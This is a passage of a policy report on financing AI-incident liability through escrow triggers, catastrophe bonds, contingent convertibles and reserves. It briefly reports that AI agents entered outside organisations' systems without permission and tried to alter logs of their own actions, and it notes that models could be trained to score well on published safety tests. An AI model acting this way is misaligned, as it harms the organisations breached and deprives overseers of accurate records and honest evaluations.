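Victims bear the larger burden because they need money during those three years. A settlement would have to count as a finding of liability, or the money would stay locked up when victims settled. An arbitrator could decide faster than a court. The contract could also allow part of the money to be paid early for urgent costs, though some of it might go to people the developer turns out not to owe.

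### The triggers applied to the incidents of 2026

The table applies example contract terms to three incidents from 2026, using the facts known by late November. The thresholds are illustrative, except for those taken from SB 53.

| Example trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court awards above $100m | No | No | No |
| Developer's own losses above $100m | Not on known figures | Not on known figures | Not on known figures |
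| An agent enters an outside organisation's systems without permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hospital or bank is offline for 24 hours | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Industry-wide AI losses from the incident above $1bn | No sign of this | No sign of this | No sign of this |
| SB 53: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1bn of property damage | No sign of this | No sign of this | No sign of this |
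| SB 53: deception of the developer | Arguable | Unclear | Unclear |
| Critical AI Occurrence | Arguable | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Regulator declares a catastrophe | None known | No; government rated the impact "low" | None known |
| Escrow after unauthorised entry, release after a finding of liability | In escrow, not released | In escrow, not released | In escrow, not released |

At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to alter logs of their own actions, which might count as a deceptive technique against the developer. OpenAI could reply that it was running a hacking test and had deliberately switched off safeguards. The statute excludes only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so a court would have to decide whether the hacking test was designed to elicit deception, and then whether the attempt to alter the logs showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

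Whether the breach was a Critical AI Occurrence depends on what the agents could have done next. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so a hidden change to a popular one could have spread widely. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, but that does not establish how close the agents came to being able to alter one.

Only the trigger for unauthorised entry clearly fired, and it fired for all three incidents. If it had released a full catastrophe payment, investors would have paid three times in one year without a known catastrophic loss. They might have paid many more times, since by early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about what it found in its agents' records. A contract could set a stricter trigger, such as entry into 1,000 computers or a day of lost hospital service. None of the three incidents caused harm on a catastrophic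 scale, so they can't show how often a stricter trigger would miss a real disaster.

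## Catastrophe bonds for AI developers and their price

Insurers have used catastrophe bonds since the mid-1990s, and investors had $67.6bn in them in late November 2026, according to the trade publication Artemis (2026). Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) shows that the second quarter set a record, with more than $11.3bn of new bonds.

As of May 2026, none of the catastrophe bonds covered the failure of a widely used AI model. Leung and colleagues compared six ways of covering such failures and expect catastrophe bonds to appear fifth, before only a government backstop. According to Singh, in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds*, insurers are considering bonds of up to $1bn for AI data centres, but these would mainly cover natural disasters such as floods. They would not cover a hospital's losses if an AI agent deleted its records.

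### How the money moves

Suppose a developer wants $500m of cover for three years and investors demand 12% a year for the risk.

1. Lawyers set up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company whose only business is this bond. The developer signs a contract with the SPV that works like an insurance policy.
2. Investors, mostly hedge funds and specialist funds, buy $500m of bonds from the SPV.
3. A trustee invests the $500m in safe assets that are easy to sell, such as short-term government debt. This is the collateral.
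4. The developer pays the SPV $60m a year, much like an insurance premium. If the collateral earns 4%, that adds $20m, and investors receive a coupon of $80m a year.
5. If nothing meets the trigger within three years, investors get their $500m back. The developer has paid $180m and has had three years of cover.
6. If an incident meets the trigger and calls for $300m, the trustee releases that sum. Investors lose it, and they get the other $200m back when the bond ends.

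Catastrophe bonds are an expensive way to provide cover because every dollar of cover needs a dollar of collateral. An insurer can back many independent policies with far less money, but it loses that advantage when the policies all depend on one AI model. Trout and colleagues attribute the bonds' high price to full collateral, and estimate that the bonds make up about 0.5% of cyber cover.

A developer with plenty of cash could also put $500m of its own into a trust. The money would earn 4% there instead of its return in the business, and the developer would lose it after an incident. If the expected loss is 2% a year, the bond is cheaper only when the developer could earn more than 14% on its own cash. AI companies in a hurry to buy computing power may well expect to earn more than that.

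### Why bankruptcy does not reach the collateral

If the developer goes bankrupt, creditors such as cloud providers and lenders can't take the bond's collateral, because the developer never owned it. A bankruptcy court divides a company's own assets among its creditors. Investors paid the collateral to the SPV, and the trustee may use it only as the bond contract allows.

If the developer owned and ran the SPV, the developer's creditors might persuade a judge to treat the two as one company. Sponsors therefore usually give the SPV an independent owner and its own directors. Everyone who deals with the SPV usually also agrees not to push it into bankruptcy.

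The money behind a catastrophe bond is only as safe as the assets the trustee buys with it. Four catastrophe bonds lost money after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, because the bank had guaranteed the value of their collateral, some of which had fallen in price. Sponsors now mostly use government debt as collateral. A bankrupt developer may also stop paying the coupon, which could end the cover. The contract therefore needs to cover victims of incidents that happened before the payments stopped, and to pay a trustee for the victims rather than the developer.

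### Two designs

Reti and Weil, writing in AI Frontiers in January 2026, propose a coupon that changes with the developer's safety practices. The developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge set by an independent score called the Catastrophic Risk Index. Like a credit rating, the index would combine several kinds of evidence into one score, which an industry consortium or a standards body would produce. It could draw on tests from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, and on audits of the kind that AVERI, a new institute for AI auditing, wants to develop. Developers would have to publish risk measurements and admit outside auditors before anyone would buy their bonds.

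A second design, the AI risk bond, lets the developer write its own trigger. It has no formula for a surcharge, so the price depends on how investors interpret the auditors' ratings of the AI system and the trigger. The auditors would judge how well the developer understands and manages its risks, rather than try to predict disasters. Investors without technical training would compare yields between bonds with different ratings. The design is aimed at the unpredictable behaviour of current systems and does not address human extinction.

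The designs differ in whether the price can change after the sale. If a developer with a fixed coupon cuts its safety team a month later, it keeps paying the same rate until it needs a new bond. A floating surcharge would rise as soon as the index changed. But investors in a floating bond also have to trust, for the whole three years, whoever keeps the index, and the developer can't be sure what its cover will cost.

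### A model of the yield that investors require

The case for AI risk bonds rests on a short model. An investor has one unit of money and puts all of it either into a safe asset or into the bond. The safe asset returns r, counting the original money, so r = 1.04 means 4% interest. The bond returns R unless the AI system's impact, Z, turns out so bad that it falls to a threshold τ or below, in which case the investor loses everything. The investor believes that Z follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean μ and spread s, so the perceived chance of losing the money is

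q = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

The investor dislikes risk, and values wealth w at 1 − e^(−a·w), where a larger a means a stronger dislike. In a competitive market the bond and the safe asset must be equally attractive:

1 − e^(−a·r) = (1 − q)·(1 − e^(−a·R)).

Solving for the extra return on the bond gives

R − r = (1/a)·ln[(1 − q) / (1 − q·e^(a·r))].

With a 2% chance of loss and r = 1.04, an investor indifferent to risk would want about 2.1 percentage points of extra yield. The formula gives 3.8 points for a = 1, 7.7 for a = 2 and 19.4 for a = 3. For a = 4 the formula has no solution, because the investor would refuse the bond at any yield.

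The required yield falls when μ rises. It also falls when s shrinks, if the threshold is worse than the expected impact. With μ = 0, τ = −4 and a = 2, cutting s from 1 to 0.8 lowers the perceived chance of loss from 1.8% to 0.7%, and the extra yield from 6.9 points to 2.4. The argument that disclosure pays for itself rests on this effect, since investors who understand a system better should see less spread in what it might do.

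The model's conclusions depend on several assumptions. Disclosure reduces s and leaves μ unchanged in the model, but an honest audit can also reveal problems, which should raise the yield. A higher μ lowers the chance of disaster only because the shape of the curve links the average to the extremes, and real systems need not follow that pattern. A more capable AI model can be more useful on an ordinary day and also more dangerous in the hands of a terrorist. The developer in the model also makes no decisions after the bond is sold, so the model can't show whether the bond would make the developer careless.

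The model's least realistic assumption is that the investor puts all their money into one bond. A fund with 1% of its money in the bond would want close to 2.1 points even if it disliked risk quite strongly, unless the bond failed when the fund's other investments were also failing. The model leaves out that possibility, although it is probably the main reason for a high yield on an AI bond.

### What $50m a year would buy

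AI Frontiers estimates an expected loss of 2% a year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6. It offers the 2% as an estimate and describes the true probability as highly uncertain. The yearly payment, as a share of the collateral, is then

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five developers each paid $10m a year, the combined $50m would support about $350m to $500m of collateral, according to AI Frontiers.

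Traders usually define the multiple as the yearly payment divided by the expected loss, so the expected loss is already in the payment and isn't added again. With an expected loss of 2%, a multiple of 4 to 6 then means a yearly payment of 8% to 12% of the cover, and $50m buys $417m to $625m of cover. Under this definition, AI Frontiers' price is a multiple of 5 to 7.

The expected loss matters more than the choice of formula.

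| Expected loss | Risk multiple | Payment, AI Frontiers' formula | Cover for $50m | Payment, usual convention | Cover for $50m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 5% | $1,000m | 4% | $1,250m |
| 1% | 6 | 7% | $714m | 6% | $833m |
| 2% | 4 | 10% | $500m | 8% | $625m |
| 2% | 6 | 14% | $357m | 12% | $417m |
| 5% | 4 | 25% | $200m | 20% | $250m |
| 5% | 6 | 35% | $143m | 30% | $167m |

The AI Frontiers sums would cover 36% to 50% of the harm from a $1bn incident, or 14% to 20% with an expected loss of 5%. Covering the whole $1bn would cost $100m to $140m a year in the first case and $250m to $350m in the second.

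The multiple would probably be lower than 4 to 6 if the expected loss rose to 5%, because investors tend to charge a lower multiple on bonds that lose money more often. *Cyber bonds and their pricing models* (2019) cites a formula fitted to earthquake bonds sold between 2006 and 2012, in which the payment is 3.35% plus 1.48 times the expected loss. That gives 6.3% for an expected loss of 2% and 10.8% for 5%, or multiples of 3.2 and 2.2. The World Bank's pandemic bonds had still lower multiples, about 1.9 for Class A and 1.5 for Class B, even though pandemics were a new risk for this market. At the earthquake prices, $50m would buy $465m of cover with an expected loss of 5%. An AI bond would almost certainly cost more, since scientists understand earthquakes better than AI incidents and earthquakes rarely move the stock market.

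It is also unclear whose risk the 2% describes. If all five developers can draw on the same $500m, it must be the chance that any of them causes a payout, or about 0.4% each. If each developer has its own 2% chance, the chance of at least one incident in a given year is 9.6%, and $50m would buy only $74m to $104m of shared cover under the AI Frontiers formula. Five separate bonds would keep the risk on each at 2%, but each would hold only $71m to $100m, and a developer couldn't draw on the others' bonds.

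AI Frontiers treats its estimate as a minimum and thinks that regulation and growing confidence could expand the market to between $3bn and $5bn within years. At 10% to 14%, that would cost developers between $300m and $700m a year, which the largest could afford. A market that size would equal up to 7% of all the money now in catastrophe bonds, which is a large share for one new risk but not unreasonable. But a bond covering the $100bn incident in the earlier examples would be bigger than the whole existing market. Insurers who specialise in AI already put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions, according to Hindustan Times.

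### Estimating a probability without past losses

An expected loss combines what could happen, how likely it is and how much it would cost. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) borrows this definition from engineers who study the safety of complex systems. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Eling also recommends basing AI insurance prices on scenarios. Suppose a $500m bond covers harm between $500m and $1bn. The probabilities in this table are invented.

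| Scenario | Yearly chance | Harm | Bond pays | Adds to bond's expected loss | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents disrupt a payment network | 1% | $700m | $200m | 0.4% | $7m |
| Cyberattack closes hospitals | 0.5% | $2bn | $500m | 0.5% | $10m |
| Attack with an engineered pathogen | 0.1% | $50bn | $500m | 0.1% | $50m |
| Total | | | | 1.0% | $67m |

The pathogen accounts for three-quarters of the expected harm but only a tenth of the bond's expected loss. If the pathogen became twice as likely, the expected loss would rise only from 1.0% to 1.1%. Investors care about how often they lose their money, and they lose the same $500m whether the harm is $1bn or $50bn, so the price of a small bond depends very little on the risk of the worst disasters.

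Since 2016 the US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme has sent insurers a detailed scenario of an event that has never happened and asked what it would cost them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want a similar exercise for AI. In the Treasury's 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware takes down a large cloud provider for up to a week. In one modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants cost more than $240bn. More than 700 insurers may have taken part in 2017, and the programme costs only $4m to $7m a year.

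Such an exercise estimates how much harm an event would do, but not how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters could be far larger than the Treasury's scenarios, and that one could set off others. But they argue that a bioweapon or a blackout does much the same damage whatever caused it, so insurers' existing skills would carry over. That seems right for estimating the cost of the harm, but it doesn't help estimate how likely AI is to cause it.

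Experts can supply the missing probabilities, but they disagree, and how their estimates are combined can determine the price. If three experts put the yearly chance at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 3.7% and the geometric mean is 1%. Priced at four times the probability, the bond would cost 14.8% a year using the ordinary average and 4% using the geometric mean.

Developers know a lot about their own systems but have a reason to understate the risks. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes setting fees for a government scheme by surveying developers alongside other experts, and rewarding honesty with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a reward if it is more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts choose "above 1%" when the group expected 15% to, those who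 chose it score well. The method relies on people's tendency to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so answering honestly gives them the best chance of a reward. It can't correct a mistake that all the experts share, and a developer that saves $20m a year through a low estimate may not care about the reward.

Capability tests produce fresh evidence, and Trout and colleagues want insurers to use the scores in place of claims data. They also suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests of how much models help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Someone still has to convert a score into a yearly chance of disaster. Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to use a model for a disastrous attack, the attack would work in 1% of cases if the model helped, and safeguards block 99.9% of the attempts. The yearly chance of disaster is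 then about 1%. If the safeguards block only 99%, it is nearly 10%. A test with 1,000 attempts and no failures can't confirm the 99.9% figure, because at the usual 95% confidence it rules out only failure rates above 0.3%. The calculation also ignores that real attackers learn from their failures.

Investors in a three-year bond would be using tests of today's model to price accidents caused by a model that nobody has trained yet. If the length of the tasks that agents can finish keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 500-fold over the bond's term. A one-year bond, or a contract that lets investors reprice every year, would be much easier to defend.

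Share prices reflect what investors expect from AI. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* notes that fear of AI-enabled hacking has helped to more than double the share price of the security firm CrowdStrike in six months. But share prices combine several beliefs, which makes it hard to infer the risk of a catastrophe from them. In the model of *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), investors buy AI shares partly as protection in case AI takes their jobs. A 1% chance of this happening roughly doubles the price-dividend ratio of AI shares relative to that of other shares, while the risk of extinction lowers it. AI share prices can therefore be high even when investors are quite fearful. Prices are no use for judging the very worst outcomes, because nobody gains from a bet that pays out after everyone is dead.

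Once AI bonds existed, their prices would carry some information about the risk, which AI Frontiers counts as a benefit, but a price alone wouldn't reveal the expected loss. A payment of 12% could mean an expected loss of 2% with a multiple of 6, or 4% with a multiple of 3. AI Frontiers also argues that a lack of buyers at plausible prices would be a sign that the danger was greater than developers assumed, but it could just as well mean that investors couldn't understand the trigger. Trout and colleagues point out that someone has to assess the risk, at some expense, before a bond can go on sale, so the market can't replace standards and audits.

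### Cyber catastrophe bonds

Bonds that cover cyberattacks are the closest thing to a precedent. Insurers sell them under Rule 144A, which allows sales to large institutions without public registration. At the end of 2025, $1.235bn of these bonds were outstanding, up from $785m a year earlier, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best cited in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. Two new bonds account for the entire increase.

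| | Beazley, PoleStar Re 2026-1 | Chubb, East Lane Re VII 2026-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $300m in three parts | $150m |
| Risk multiple | 5.1 to 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Multiple on the insurer's 2024 issue | 10.5 to 11.3 | 6.7 |
| What counts towards the trigger | Large single events | Losses added up over a period |

By comparison, property catastrophe bonds paid an average multiple of 2.97 in 2025.

These multiples are a better guide to a first AI bond than the range of 2 to 5 that AI Frontiers takes from catastrophe bonds in general. At an expected loss of 2%, Beazley's latest multiples would mean paying investors 10% to 17% of the cover each year. At those rates, $50m a year would buy $294m to $490m of cover, which is not far from the AI Frontiers estimate. At Beazley's 2024 multiples, it would buy only about $220m to $240m.

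AM Best thinks the multiples fell partly because Beazley and Chubb taught investors about their portfolios and were open about their models and prices. If so, this is evidence that disclosure makes a bond cheaper. But AM Best's *Catastrophe Bond Market Growth Accelerates, As Loss Multipliers Compress* (2026) describes a softening market in which catastrophe bonds in general were getting cheaper, and two insurers are too few to separate the effect of disclosure from that of the market. Artemis also quotes two brokers at Gallagher Re who say the extra charge for a new kind of bond is steadily shrinking.

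Beazley returned to the market on 23 November 2026 with a fifth bond, according to Evans (2026) in *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*. It is excess-of-loss cover, which pays only for the part of Beazley's losses above a set level. If that level were $500m, for example, a loss of $600m would trigger a payment of $100m. The fund manager Man Group expects existing cyber bonds to withstand the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, because most count each event separately and start to pay only at a high level of loss, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news* (2026). These terms protect investors but make the bonds less useful to anyone who needs the money. Ten AI-assisted attacks that each cost $100m would trigger no payment from such a bond, unless the contract added them up as Chubb's does.

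The market for cyber catastrophe bonds has grown slowly, for reasons that may not apply to AI. By September 2026, nobody had sold a new cyber bond that year. In Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026), Brittany Baker of the modelling firm CyberCube said that investors were willing, but ordinary reinsurance had become cheap enough that insurers did not need the bonds. AI developers who want billions in liability cover have no cheap reinsurance to use instead.

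The bonds sold by Beazley and Chubb are an imperfect precedent because a frontier developer would be selling a bond on its own behaviour, while the two insurers don't write the software that fails. The insurers also cover many companies, have claims records, and bear the first part of any loss themselves.

### Investors' objections

Much of the appeal of ordinary catastrophe bonds is that hurricanes don't make share prices fall, but an AI disaster probably would. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT's launch, so most large investors are already invested in AI.

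A textbook formula gives an idea of what this costs. If a bond is a small part of a portfolio, and the incident that triggers it also cuts the rest of the portfolio by a share d, the fair risk multiple is about

(1 / (1 − d))^γ,

where γ measures dislike of risk. With γ = 3, a fall of 10% gives a multiple of 1.4, a fall of 30% gives 2.9 and a fall of 40% gives 4.6. Correlation alone would therefore justify the multiples in AI Frontiers only if the incident came with a market crash. A $1bn incident need not do that, so the objection has more force against bonds for larger disasters. For a $1bn bond, most of the multiple would have to come from ignorance of the risk, and ignorance can shrink as investors learn.

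AI Frontiers replies that investors can protect themselves by buying the bond and betting against technology shares. The bet is expensive. For a 40% fall in AI shares to offset the loss of a $100m bond, an investor would have to sell $250m of borrowed shares. In a year when those shares rise by 10%, the investor would lose $25m on them, about twice the $12m the developer pays for the bond at 12%. Options would cap the loss, for a fee. Investors who already want to bet against AI shares might welcome the bond's income, but there may not be enough of them to supply $5bn.

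The developer also knows more about its own risk than the people buying its bonds. Suppose one developer has a 1% yearly chance of a payout and another has 4%, and investors can't tell them apart. If investors charge four times the average chance of 2.5%, both developers pay 10%. The safer developer, whose fair price is 4%, would rather not issue bonds. That leaves only the riskier one, and once investors realise this they charge it 16%. Outside audits are meant to prevent this, and a developer could also show confidence by paying the first part of any loss itself. If the law made every developer issue bonds, the safer ones couldn't leave, but they would still be overpaying.

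Information that the developer learns after selling the bonds is harder to deal with. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks before it told Services Australia. An investor who bought its bonds in those weeks would have been trading against people with better information, so the contract would need to require the developer to tell all bondholders about incidents quickly and at the same time.

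Developers could game the Catastrophic Risk Index. If a better score cut the payment on a $500m bond from 14% to 10%, the developer would save $20m a year, so it would look for the cheapest way to improve its score. That might be better security, but it might also be training a model to do well on the published tests or moving dangerous work into a part of the company that the index doesn't examine.

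Credit ratings have long had the same problem, since the company that wants a good rating usually pays for it. The remedies suggested for AI bonds come from that experience. A neutral body would assign auditors in rotation, auditors couldn't sell advice to the companies they rate, and an oversight board would recheck some of their reports at random. These rules would stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor. They would do less about the shortage of people who can test a frontier model, or about developers limiting what auditors can see. An index built on access as limited as METR and Redwood had after the Hugging Face breach wouldn't measure how well the safeguards worked, which investors would badly want to know.

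## Convertible and write-down securities for AI developers

An AI developer could sell bonds that turn into shares or lose their face value after a serious safety incident, much as banks' contingent convertible bonds (CoCos) do when capital runs low. Nobody seems to have published a proposal for such a security, though the AI Frontiers plan for catastrophe bonds comes closest. The contracts below are adapted from bank practice, and no investor has priced one.

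Anthropic has already issued convertible notes, which holders can choose to swap for shares, a profitable option when the company does well. A contingent convertible bond (CoCo) would instead convert after something had gone badly wrong, whether or not its holders wanted shares.

### What a write-down does for victims

Suppose a developer has $100bn of assets, $10bn of ordinary debt and $10bn of contingent debt, so its equity is $80bn. Its model causes an incident, and a court orders the developer to pay $85bn. Claims now total $105bn, so the developer is insolvent. If the incident met the trigger, the contingent debt is written off and claims fall to $95bn. The developer can then pay everyone and keep $5bn.

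If customers leave after the incident and assets fall to $70bn, the write-down still cuts claims to $95bn, but the developer is $25bn short. Investors paid $10bn in cash for the contingent debt upfront, and the developer has since spent it on chips and salaries. The trigger cancels this debt but brings in no new cash for victims.

If the same investors had bought a catastrophe bond, their $10bn would have stayed in a trust, where the developer's financial troubles could not affect it. The table shows how much of the $85bn the victims would recover in each case, assuming that they rank equally with ordinary lenders and that bankruptcy itself costs nothing. In the last column, the developer starts with $90bn of its own assets because the other $10bn is in the trust.

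| Fall in the developer's assets | Contingent debt remains, ranked equally with victims | Contingent debt written off | $10bn in a trust instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $81.0bn | $85bn | $85bn |
| 30% | $56.7bn | $62.6bn | $65.6bn |
| 90% | $8.1bn | $8.9bn | $17.9bn |

A much simpler clause, ranking the contingent debt below victims and ordinary lenders in bankruptcy, would produce the same figures as the write-down. The write-down is more useful only if it prevents the bankruptcy. If bankruptcy destroyed a fifth of the developer's $100bn in assets, the remaining $80bn would have to cover $95bn of claims, and the victims would get $71.6bn instead of $85bn. But the write-down prevents bankruptcy only when assets are between $95bn and $105bn. Above that range the developer can pay everyone without the write-down, and below it the developer fails even with it.

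Contingent debt also matters less to a company that has little debt. The example bank had $7bn of equity and $3bn of CoCos, so the CoCos let it lose 43% more before it became insolvent. For the developer, with $80bn of equity, the increase is 12.5%. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense. If that is right, their shareholders already provide most of the buffer that CoCos were meant to give banks.

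A safety-incident trigger could also fire years before any judgment. The write-down would immediately raise the developer's equity from $80bn to $90bn. If the victims then failed to prove their case, the shareholders would keep the extra $10bn. A plain write-down is therefore a bad contract for a company that chooses its own safeguards, and the variants below differ mainly in who gets the $10bn.

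### Who loses and who gains control

| Variant | Who loses | Who gains control | What victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion into shares for investors | Old shareholders if the conversion price is low, investors if it is high | Investors, if the shares carry enough votes | Nothing directly, but fewer creditors compete with them |
| Shares issued to a victims' trust | Old shareholders | The trust, if the shares carry enough votes | Shares, at whatever price the trust can sell them |
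| Write-down, with the saving paid into a fund | Investors | Nobody | Cash, up to the amount written off |
| Forfeited executive pay | Executives and senior staff | Nobody | The forfeited sum, if the contract sends it to them |

If the $10bn of contingent debt converted into shares in half the company before any judgment, the old shareholders' stake would fall from $80bn to $45bn, so they would have good reason to fear conversion. The investors holding the debt would receive a windfall unless a judgment followed. After the $85bn award, the whole company would be worth $5bn and the investors' half only $2.5bn.

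Melin and Panjwani say that sudden jumps in asset values would not change the basic logic of their conversion terms, but this is hard to accept when the issuer is an AI developer. They also mention a design by Pennacchi, Vermaelen and Wolff in which existing shareholders may buy the new shares at the bond's par value. In a bank, that money would repay the bondholders. An AI developer's contract could send it to victims instead. This would bring in new cash, but only if shareholders still thought the company was worth saving.

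In a variant that needs no debt, the developer would promise in advance to issue new shares to a trust after an incident, and the trust would sell them to compensate victims. As a precedent, a trust for asbestos victims came to own most of the manufacturer Johns-Manville after its bankruptcy.

At the $1.1tn valuation of its share sale, a tenth of Anthropic would be worth $110bn, more than investors have in all catastrophe bonds. But the trust would receive its shares just after an incident, when they might have lost most of their value. The shares are volatile even without an incident. They fell 27% between opening at $111.50 on 19 November and closing at $81.90 the following Tuesday, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. To own a tenth of the company, the trust would need about 1.5bn new shares, 50% more than Anthropic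 sold in its record offering. Selling them quickly would push the price down further.

Victims wouldn't have to accept shares in place of damages, because they never signed the promise. They would keep their claims for whatever the trust didn't pay. The trust would also have a conflict of interest, since it would have more money for victims if the developer sold more AI, perhaps including the model that had hurt them.

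A write-down could also require the developer to pay the $10bn it no longer owes investors into a victims' fund. This would remove the shareholders' windfall but leave them no worse off than before the trigger, so the only financial pressure on them would come from the coupon that investors demand at the start.

Cancelling bonds also saves the developer money over time rather than giving it cash immediately. If the cancelled bonds paid 8% and were due in 2036, the developer would save $800m a year in interest until then, and the $10bn principal only in 2036. A contract that required the developer to pay victims the full amount at once could bankrupt it if it were already struggling. If the contract instead let the developer pay as the savings arrived, victims would wait ten years for full payment and could lose what they were still owed if the developer failed.

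Suppose a developer holds back $20m of pay from each of 200 executives and senior researchers for five years, and cancels it after an incident. The $4bn would cover less than 5% of the $85bn judgment. But the threat of losing it might deter carelessness better than a larger loss spread over millions of shareholders, because the executives and researchers decide which safeguards to switch off. An opinion article on Common Dreams goes further and suggests making executives and directors personally liable if they certify a model as safe without due care, with no insurance or reimbursement from the company.

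The deferral would need to last long enough for lawsuits over an incident to be resolved. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's co-founders agreed not to sell their shares for up to 365 days after the listing, but a lawsuit could easily take longer. The contract would also have to specify who receives forfeited shares. If the company cancelled them, the other shareholders would each own slightly more of the company, and the victims would get nothing from the forfeiture.

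### Most of the debt is somewhere else

Write-downs cancel debt, and OpenAI had none in June 2026, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). Much of the borrowing that funds OpenAI was done by its investor SoftBank, which has committed close to $65bn to the company. In September, SoftBank began selling more than $11bn of bonds to fund part of that commitment, according to *SoftBank launches $11 billion bond sale to fund OpenAI investment* (Business Standard, 2026). Cancelling those bonds after an OpenAI incident would reduce SoftBank's debt without compensating the victims.

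Anthropic owed $6.2bn at the end of June, all of it in convertible notes held by Amazon, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Separate companies have raised far more to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. The first of these deals raised $35bn, most of it with support from the chipmaker Broadcom, and Broadcom later announced another for $63bn. Writing down the debt of one of those companies would help Anthropic only if it also lowered Anthropic's rent.

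Anthropic owes far more under its contracts for computing power. The money freed by cancelling $10bn of debt would cover less than eight weeks of the payments due over the next year. *Anthropic's IPO* (Daily Sabah, 2026) notes that many parts of these contracts can't be cancelled or require payment however much the company uses.

If the developer in the example failed with $70bn of assets, and its cloud providers could claim $100bn for broken contracts, total claims after the write-down would be $195bn. The victims would recover $30.5bn, instead of the $62.6bn they would recover without the cloud providers' claims. A clause that reduced or suspended compute payments after an incident could therefore help victims more than contingent debt. Common Dreams argues for a related legal power to pause training or deployment, which compute contracts could not override. Cloud providers would presumably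 charge for the risk, and their own lenders might object.

Anthropic may borrow more, which would make contingent debt more relevant. The Business Times reports that the company has a $15bn credit line from banks and an option to issue another $77bn of convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google. The three could in principle agree to add an incident clause to those notes. They know Anthropic's business much better than an ordinary bond fund does. Amazon and Google also each own more than $100bn of its shares, which already gives them a strong interest in its safety but means that an incident would cause them losses on both the shares and the notes. Google also competes with Anthropic, so a clause that gave it a larger stake after an accident would be very awkward.

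### Votes, listing and the cost of borrowing

A conversion large enough to give new shareholders control of an ordinary company wouldn't give them control of Anthropic. The seven co-founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote, and thezvi points out that this percentage stays the same however many ordinary shares the company issues. Investors or a victims' trust could therefore own most of Anthropic's economic value and still lose every ordinary vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects four of the seven directors.

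That weakens the threat of conversion for founders who care more about running the company than about money. If the founders agreed, a contract could transfer their votes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust after an incident. But the trust would be an odd choice to supervise safety if thezvi is right that it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

A public listing makes share-based variants more practical because the shares have a daily price and a trust can sell them. OpenAI has pushed its listing to next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so a trust that received its shares today would have to find private buyers. Listing can also help a company borrow more. SpaceX sold $25bn of bonds after its share sale in June, and *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) describes bankers pressing both AI companies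 to get investment-grade ratings quickly.

Anthropic doesn't have a credit rating yet. Bond managers expect the main agencies to rate it one or two notches below investment grade, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Junior debt from its financing deals has traded at yields above 10%, although thezvi had put the figure at around 8.5%. If investors priced an incident clause like a catastrophe bond, with an expected loss of 2% and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, the clause would add 8 to 12 percentage points to the yield. On $10bn of bonds, that is $800m to $1.2bn a year. The increase might be smaller, because the existing yield probably includes some of the same risk.

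The market for such a bond would also be much smaller than the one for safe corporate debt. NDTV Profit puts the US junk bond market at about $1.7tn and the investment-grade market at $8.6tn. By September, many investors were trying to reduce their exposure to AI companies. They were buying more than $9bn a week of credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default, on the bonds of seven large technology companies, up from $2bn in July, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, SpaceX Detail New Financing Plans as Capital Squeeze Hits AI Industry* (2026).

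Banks accept the cost of contingent convertible bonds (CoCos) because regulators count them as capital. AI developers have no capital requirement to meet, so they have little reason to issue them.

### Risk-weighted reserves

A regulator could create such a requirement. Under the Basel rules, a bank's minimum total capital is

8% × the sum of (risk weight × amount) over all its assets.

A bank needs $8m of capital for a $100m loan with a risk weight of 100%, and $4m for one with a risk weight of 50%. One proposal for AI would have developers hold a reserve equal to a percentage of the revenue from each model. Its illustrative rates are 1% to 3% for narrow systems whose outputs can mostly be checked by formal proof, 5% to 10% for general models that have passed outside tests, and 20% to 35% or more for highly capable models that nobody can verify.

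Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96bn, or about $68bn a year. If all of it came from models in the top band, the reserve would be roughly $14bn to $24bn. Lowering the reserve from 35% to 5% of revenue would free about $20bn, and if that money earned ten percentage points more in the business than in government debt, the company would gain $2bn a year. This would give the company a serious incentive to make its models easier to verify before any incident occurred.

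A capital requirement doesn't ensure that a developer has cash, because the developer could meet it with shareholders' money that it had already spent on chips. Only a requirement to hold safe assets would keep cash available, and victims would need first claim on those assets. Such a reserve would effectively be prefunded collateral.

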